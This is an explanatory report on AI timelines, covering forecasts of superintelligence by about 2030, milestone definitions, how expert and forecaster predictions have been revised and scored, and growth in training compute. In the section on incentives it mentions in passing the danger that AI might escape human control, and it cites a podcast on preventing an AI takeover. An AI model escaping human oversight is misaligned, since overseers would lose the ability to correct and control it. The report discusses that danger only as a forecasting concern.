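# Fast and slow AI timelines: whether superintelligence will arrive by about 2030, and what that means for enhancing humans or building AI quickly

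## What does a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. This report covers forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many forecasters now expect it by about 2030, a few expect it sooner, and others think it is decades away. The date affects how long governments and researchers have to prepare, and whether people could make themselves more intelligent before AI surpasses them.

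The phrase "superintelligence by 2030" is vague. It can refer to a system inside a laboratory or to a transformed economy, and people who use it may be nearly certain or see a one in three chance. Most of them also make assumptions about politics, often without stating them.

### The milestones

The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but almost everyone who uses the term defines it differently. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

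The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has largely stopped using the word. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces it with a series of narrower milestones, each with its own test.

The least advanced milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Under the technical definition, the AI must do the company's coding as fast as its human programmers would without AI, using only 5% of the company's computing power.

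Coding is only part of AI research. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running and work out what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher can code and has research taste equal to that of the best human in the field. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company at that point would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human team working without AI.

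Both of those milestones concern one industry, whereas Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project illustrates this by asking whether the system, if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States.

Superintelligence comes last, and here the group offers a measurement. The gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The group measures such gaps in standard deviations, a statistical unit of distance from the middle of a population. If *s* stands for that distance, the condition is

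*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)]

which puts the AI three times as far from the median as the best human is. Nobody could run this test today, but it does show how far above "better than any human" the top rung sits. Other definitions look at output instead. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, whose essay the Russian site iXBT summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026) ("What comes after AGI"), reserves the word for AI that reliably outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years.

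A Superhuman AI Researcher is by definition also an Automated Coder, so it cannot arrive before an Automated Coder does. That the next milestone will follow is a prediction, since an AI could in principle master AI research and still be poor at law or medicine. Forecasters expect that gap to close fast because such an AI could build better AI, but the group admits that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

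### Different years, same evidence

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Someone at the low end of that range could truthfully answer either "2027" or "2028 or later", depending on which milestone they were asked about.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave forecasts for two levels of AGI in a single interview. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds that by 2028 an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, between 2031 and 2034 if the first agent arrives in 2028.

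Definitions do not explain every disagreement. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do any task better than people and without their help, but 2116 for the point at which every job could be fully automated. Those milestones are closely related, and it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate once machines beat people at every task. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the question asked for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability. The group concludes that most experts have not thought much about the matter, which seems right.

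### Median and most likely year

A timeline is properly a probability distribution over many years, and any single date is a summary of it. For example, in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander puts the chance of AGI, as he defines it, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Although his headline date is 2034, a simple estimate from his numbers gives AGI roughly a 36% chance of arriving by 2030. The estimate assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between the points he gives. From 2027 to 2034 it rises 25 percentage points, or about 3.6 points a year, so the three years to 2030 add about 11 points to the 25% he gives for 2027.

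Alexander's 2034 figure is the median, the date by which he gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode, the single most likely year, is much earlier. He puts a quarter of his probability in the 18 months or so between June 2026 and the end of 2027, which is about 17 percentage points a year. He spreads the next quarter over seven years and the one after that over eleven. His most likely year is therefore about 2027, although he thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive after 2027 as by the end of that year.

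Most AI timelines extend further after the median than before it, because the technology cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. In an extreme case from December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, the late side is so long partly because growth in computing power and research staff is projected to slow, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

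Confusing the mode with the median has already produced false news reports. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had considered that year the most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time that his median had already slipped to 2028 and that his co-authors' medians were later still. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median-based estimate and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so there was a real delay, but the newspapers had measured it wrongly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were partly to blame because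 they had not displayed their medians prominently. Even in August 2026, Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), that one could debate whether the scenario's "most likely" timeline meant the median or the mode.

### If nobody slows down

Many forecasts are conditional. Those of Lifland and colleagues apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, because the supporting documents implied an allowance for political delay while some of the forecasters assumed none. Since August 2026, their dates have described what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

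There is a good case for making a forecast that assumes governments do nothing, because a government cannot learn what to expect in that case from a forecast that mixes technical judgement with a guess about politics. But a conditional forecast of 2027 is no evidence that a slowdown would fail, and if governments halted development before then, an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. Lifland and colleagues therefore do not contradict themselves when they forecast automated AI research in 2027 and, in the same post, call for a pause that would prevent it.

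### Capability and effect

A reader of Alexander's post took the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean a 25% chance that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet on it in the comments. Other readers objected that what AI can do is a separate question from what employers use it for. Companies sign multi-year contracts, regulators move slowly, and someone has to fit the new system to existing procedures.

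Alexander gives a separate probability distribution for this delay, the "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He estimates a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. The "superhuman gap", the step beyond human level, ends with AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting under a year, 50% under four and 75% under ten. A third gap ends with AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting under two years and 50% under ten.

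Combining the gaps with the AGI dates gives a rough chance of each event by the end of 2030. For example, if AGI arrives at the end of 2027, three years remain, and straight-line interpolation gives a 42% chance that the superhuman gap is shorter than that. Multiplying this by the 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 gives about 10 percentage points. The chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030 and the gap still closes in time adds about three more.

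| Event | Implied chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 36% |
| AI obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 13% |
| AI able to advance technology by a century in a year | 9% |
| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 8% |

These figures are probably somewhat low, because the arithmetic treats each gap as independent of the date of AGI. Alexander cites AI improving AI as a reason for both early AGI and short gaps. Still, one person's beliefs give probabilities from 8% to 36% for "2030", depending on which event is being forecast.

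Alexander expects that in most cases AI will surpass the best human minds before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through workplaces, because his median superhuman gap is shorter than his median diffusion gap. If so, mass unemployment would be the wrong signal to wait for before acting.

### Where 2030 comes from

The 2030 date is older than today's AI technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware. His milestone was looser than today's definitions of superintelligence, because besides machines he also counted computer networks, people closely joined to computers, and people whom biologists had made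 more intelligent.

Others reached similar dates by estimating when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and since 2001 Legg has given even odds that it will do so by 2028. The same method can lead to quite different dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict 2010, and later changed the date to 2040.

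The current case for 2030 starts from trends in AI itself. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, learning from trial and reward, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026) checked the argument in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that all four were still working. Older forecasts gave similar dates, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both the old and new forecasts rely partly on the growth of computing power.

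### The choice

Vinge also described an alternative to AI, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. The modern version is human enhancement, which means raising human intelligence by genetic, neural or computational means so that more capable people are in charge when superintelligence arrives. A second option is to build superintelligence quickly, because of what it could do or out of fear of who else might build it. Vinge expected people to act on that fear, and thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. A third option is to slow AI development, which might also leave enough time for enhancement.

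How these courses compare depends on the whole distribution of possible AGI arrival dates. An enhancement method that takes twenty years is useless if AGI arrives in 2027, unless it is paired with a slowdown, but could be decisive if AGI arrives after 2045. Alexander gives each of these timelines a 25% chance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events happening after 2027, or if it has no fallback if they happen later.

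## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how good is their record?

Within about a fortnight in November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence years earlier. A standing panel of several hundred people last answered the question in the spring, when it expected AGI around 2050. Before November, most people on both sides of the debate over timelines had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

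### Current forecasts

Lifland and colleagues give some of the earliest dates, with roughly even odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, gives a similar figure: Mowshowitz quotes him as saying there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, called Christiano's timelines relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. He told an audience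 in Toronto that by the end of that period there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Patel has also changed his forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

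Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks they are too large. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. If companies kept going at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility.

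The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, can be compared directly because they answered the same question in the same conversation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will speed up its own development and become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance. He doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development for long with a fixed amount of computing power, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Both men agreed that the gap was not very important because either probability would justify serious preparation, which seems right.

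Company leaders have given similar dates in less precise terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes another statement, in which Amodei called 2026 or 2027 possible and 2030 almost certainly the latest.

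Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would probably come before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. Later that year he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes this remark under the headline *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, which goes further than Altman did, because a machine can do things people cannot without being more intelligent overall.

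In February 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires general robotic skills, which may come late, but not the ability to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

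| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
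| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert, through self-improvement | 10–20% within three years |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | 2025 | "Minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
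| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027; almost certainly by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel (median) | April–May 2026 | AGI at the level of a top-tenth professional | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The Metaculus and panel figures predate autumn 2026, so part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may be due to forecasters having different information.

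### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to track opinion on AI over three years. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research. Each of the first surveys took a median of 44 minutes, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

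In its eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panellists about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happened.

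In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that superintelligence will arrive before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread the 2050 figure as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the overall chances:

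- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, midway between the last two dates. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions as though one person had answered both.

These experts' forecasts differ from those of Lifland and colleagues partly because the questions were different. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not meet the institute's definition if the company that built it kept it for its own research, because nobody could buy it, or if it cost ten times as much as the people it replaced. Panellists might also take a year or two to agree on whether a system met the definition.

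But these details cannot account for a difference of thirty years. Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the difference comes from how fast forecasters expect AI to improve once it can do long programming tasks. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. So the typical expert expects AI to reach that level by 2030 but to take another two decades to match top professionals in every field. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect this later progress to be fast because AI would by then be doing the AI research.

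Experts' expectations for AI have risen modestly since 2025. The institute repeated a question from its first survey, which asked panellists to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

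In the panel's first year, the institute asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The widely reported result was 23%, which Gizmodo described as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. But someone who felt sure that events would be ambiguous, and that about a quarter of the panel would call them rapid, would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute revised its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*. The eighth survey instead asks directly for a probability, although the outcome still depends on what panellists will say.

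### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has kept a better public record of how its forecasts have changed than most forecasters have. The table gives its two best-known members' median dates for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
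| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The first row dates from the publication of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later over the rest of 2025. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model behind the scenario and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 based on a new model that the group published in December. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

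The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* misreported this in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Some of the articles compared an old most likely year with a new median, the mistake described in the previous section, and also implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. The group was never confident of that year, and *AI 2027* stressed its uncertainty several times.

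Four of the five also mixed up the forecasters. The new model's website used Lifland's settings by default, as a note in the corner explained, and journalists mistook the dates shown for Kokotajlo's. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon"), repeated the *Guardian*'s story that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected superintelligence in 2034, a date that probably came from the website. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default and added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

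By April, the AI Futures Project had made its forecast for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three working years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this second change alone made the forecast roughly six months earlier.

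The group also compares real events with its scenario. In April it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches fully automated coding after about two years, so at that pace it would take about three years and arrive in 2028. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, fully automated coding would take two and a half years and arrive in late 2027, which was Kokotajlo's median at the time. The group described this as little change and said it felt somewhat more confident because three separate methods now gave similar dates.

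Less than three months later they revised their forecasts again, by much more. In August Lifland had given the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives a little under one in five by the end of 2027. In November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by then.

This is a very large revision for so little new evidence. METR's assessment implied that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Under the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues decided that the model was wrong, rather than METR's assessment, but could not settle on why. They said that they had rushed the post out because it was urgent and that it might contain modelling errors, though probably none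 that would overturn the conclusion.

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters changed their forecasts in the right direction but should have done so sooner. METR had confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace, and he thinks people should have expected that result. If he is right, forecasters who trusted the companies' statements would have changed their forecasts gradually through the year and made a smaller change in November.

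A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should have made it already, so a good series of forecasts should move both earlier and later. In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060. He then revised it to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Kokotajlo's forecast went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022 without ever moving later. Both seem to have responded too little to new evidence during those years. Since 2025 they have revised their forecasts in both directions, which is better, but the changes are so large that nobody should treat the latest dates as settled.

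### How past forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have been a good forecast.

Revenue is one of the clearest cases in which forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual annualized revenue was then about $65 billion.

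Predictions about mathematics were further off. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

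Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged what a small rise in a low score means. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and if the same progress continues, a score of 10% should next rise to 20%, not 12%. Anyone who counts percentage points will think progress on a test is slow until shortly before AI masters it.

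Researchers made an even larger error about open problems. In December 2024, more than a thousand people who had published at leading AI conferences gave 2054 as their median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026 after 88 hours of work, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

The expert panel was at least divided on this point. In 2025, its most optimistic quarter gave AI an 81% chance of success on a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while its least optimistic quarter gave it 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, foresaw this kind of progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

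Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress before the 18 months Todd describes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Experts predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, but Google's system did it in July 2025. Also in 2022, AI researchers predicted that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

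One group of forecasters with short timelines and alarming views about AI predicted the pace of progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey whose participants were mostly early in their careers and close to the AI safety community. Their median forecast was about right on most of the tests related to AI research. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

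Some predictions were too early. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and it was not. Moravec's forecast of 2010 was also wrong. Amodei's record is mixed so far. In 2023 he thought, correctly, that within two or three years a person could talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. His larger prediction, that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by the end of 2027, is still open.

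The long history of premature dates for human-level AI does not offset Todd's results, because the two lists are not comparable. AGI has not yet arrived, so the only AGI forecasts that can have failed are those that named a date already past. Someone who said 2060 could be wrong by thirty years and nobody would know yet. The early failures show that confident people can be badly wrong about a date, which is a good argument against certainty about 2027. But they are very weak evidence about whether today's forecasts as a whole are too early or too late.

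Todd's scoring has limits as well. Scores on mathematics and programming tests and revenue figures all rose with the same acceleration after 2024. A forecaster who missed that one development would be wrong on every measure, so dozens of such misses are closer to one large miss than to dozens of separate ones. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The typical forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%, which is higher but not drastically so. Forecasters have mainly underestimated what AI can do and what customers will pay for it, while their view of how fast it changes the wider economy has held up.

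A good record over 18 months is also only modest evidence that a forecaster will be right about superintelligence. Forecasters can predict a test score mostly by extending a curve, but to predict superintelligence they have to judge whether the curve measures the right thing and whether AI itself will speed up progress.

### Selection and incentives

Every group in the table has some reason to favor earlier or later dates. Company leaders gain the most from predicting early dates, which helps them attract investors and staff, and people who doubted that AGI was near would be less likely to start an AI company. But these leaders also see new models months before anyone else, and in Todd's comparison their forecasts needed only a small correction. The incentive also does not affect every executive equally. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has compared the excitement about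 AGI to hypnosis.

Christiano's case is harder to explain by self-interest. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks only for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), and he argues for a slowdown, which would cost the company money. But he has spent his career on the danger that AI might escape human control, which may make signs of that danger more vivid to him. Erdil works for an AI company and has a median of 2040, so an employer's interests clearly aren't enough to determine a person's forecast.

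Surveying AI researchers in general removes much of this selection, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 of them. But being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The previous section described the gap of 69 years between two nearly equivalent milestones. Worse, the researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would beat people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. AI research is one of the tasks, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. The survey is now more than three years old and is mainly useful as a record of how unprepared the field was. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the median date for machines beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

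Superforecasters have a proven record but often know little about AI. In 2022 a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, after making predictions about computing power that soon proved too low. Part of the problem may be that over a year or two, most geopolitical questions end with little change, so tournaments reward forecasters who expect this. That expectation has produced poor forecasts about AI since 2022. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an equally strong record and much more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when asked in 2023. But its members chose to spend their time on AI, so the group probably includes few people who think AI is unimportant.

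This last kind of selection affects the whole field. People who conclude that superintelligence is a century away are unlikely to spend years forecasting it. Metaculus users who answer questions about AGI are probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average user, and the staff of the AI Futures Project left other careers because they thought the matter was urgent. It is therefore sensible to expect superintelligence a little later than these forecasters do.

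It is hard to know how much to discount these forecasts. In 2021 Lifland discounted his own because he thought people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines, and his median was 2060. Five years later, he expects AI research to be automated in 2027.

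## How long can computing power for AI keep growing?

Forecasts of superintelligence by about 2030 mostly start from the resources that go into AI. Developers train each generation of models with far more calculations than the last and also get more out of each calculation, which has so far made the models more capable. This growth will probably continue until about 2028. Soon after 2030, it would cost more than today's economy could plausibly support, so AI's inputs will start to grow more slowly unless AI transforms the economy first.

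### Twelve times more each year

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones.

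Most of this growth, roughly three-quarters on a logarithmic scale, comes from spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which roughly matches the total growth.

Better software adds to this. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the calculations, a company that adopts it can do as much as if it had three times as many chips. Forecasters combine the two kinds of growth as effective compute:

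effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency from better software

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from 80,000 Hours, estimated in October 2026 that training compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which together multiply effective compute by 12 each year. With Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold growth in training compute, the multiple would be 15. If these trends continue, by about 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 had a similar advantage over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

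The software figure is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates about threefold a year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and gets a much higher number. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Ho's range alone means that effective compute grows between tenfold and 250-fold a year. Companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and the estimates mostly miss improvements in the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

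Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. Better training data probably explains a lot of it, and some methods help mainly at large scale. In one experiment he cites, switching from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress may therefore be a by-product of growing compute, in which case software progress will slow when compute growth does.

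### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compared the trend at the time, fourfold growth a year in computing power, with four possible limits: electric power, chip production, data and latency. Latency is the delay as each step of a calculation waits for the one before, and it sets a minimum time for training a model of a given size.

| Limit | Largest training run it would allow by 2030 |
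|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It forecast that power would run short first, then chips.

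The largest known training runs at first grew at this rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth over the next 28 months would multiply that by 25, giving 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates the same figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

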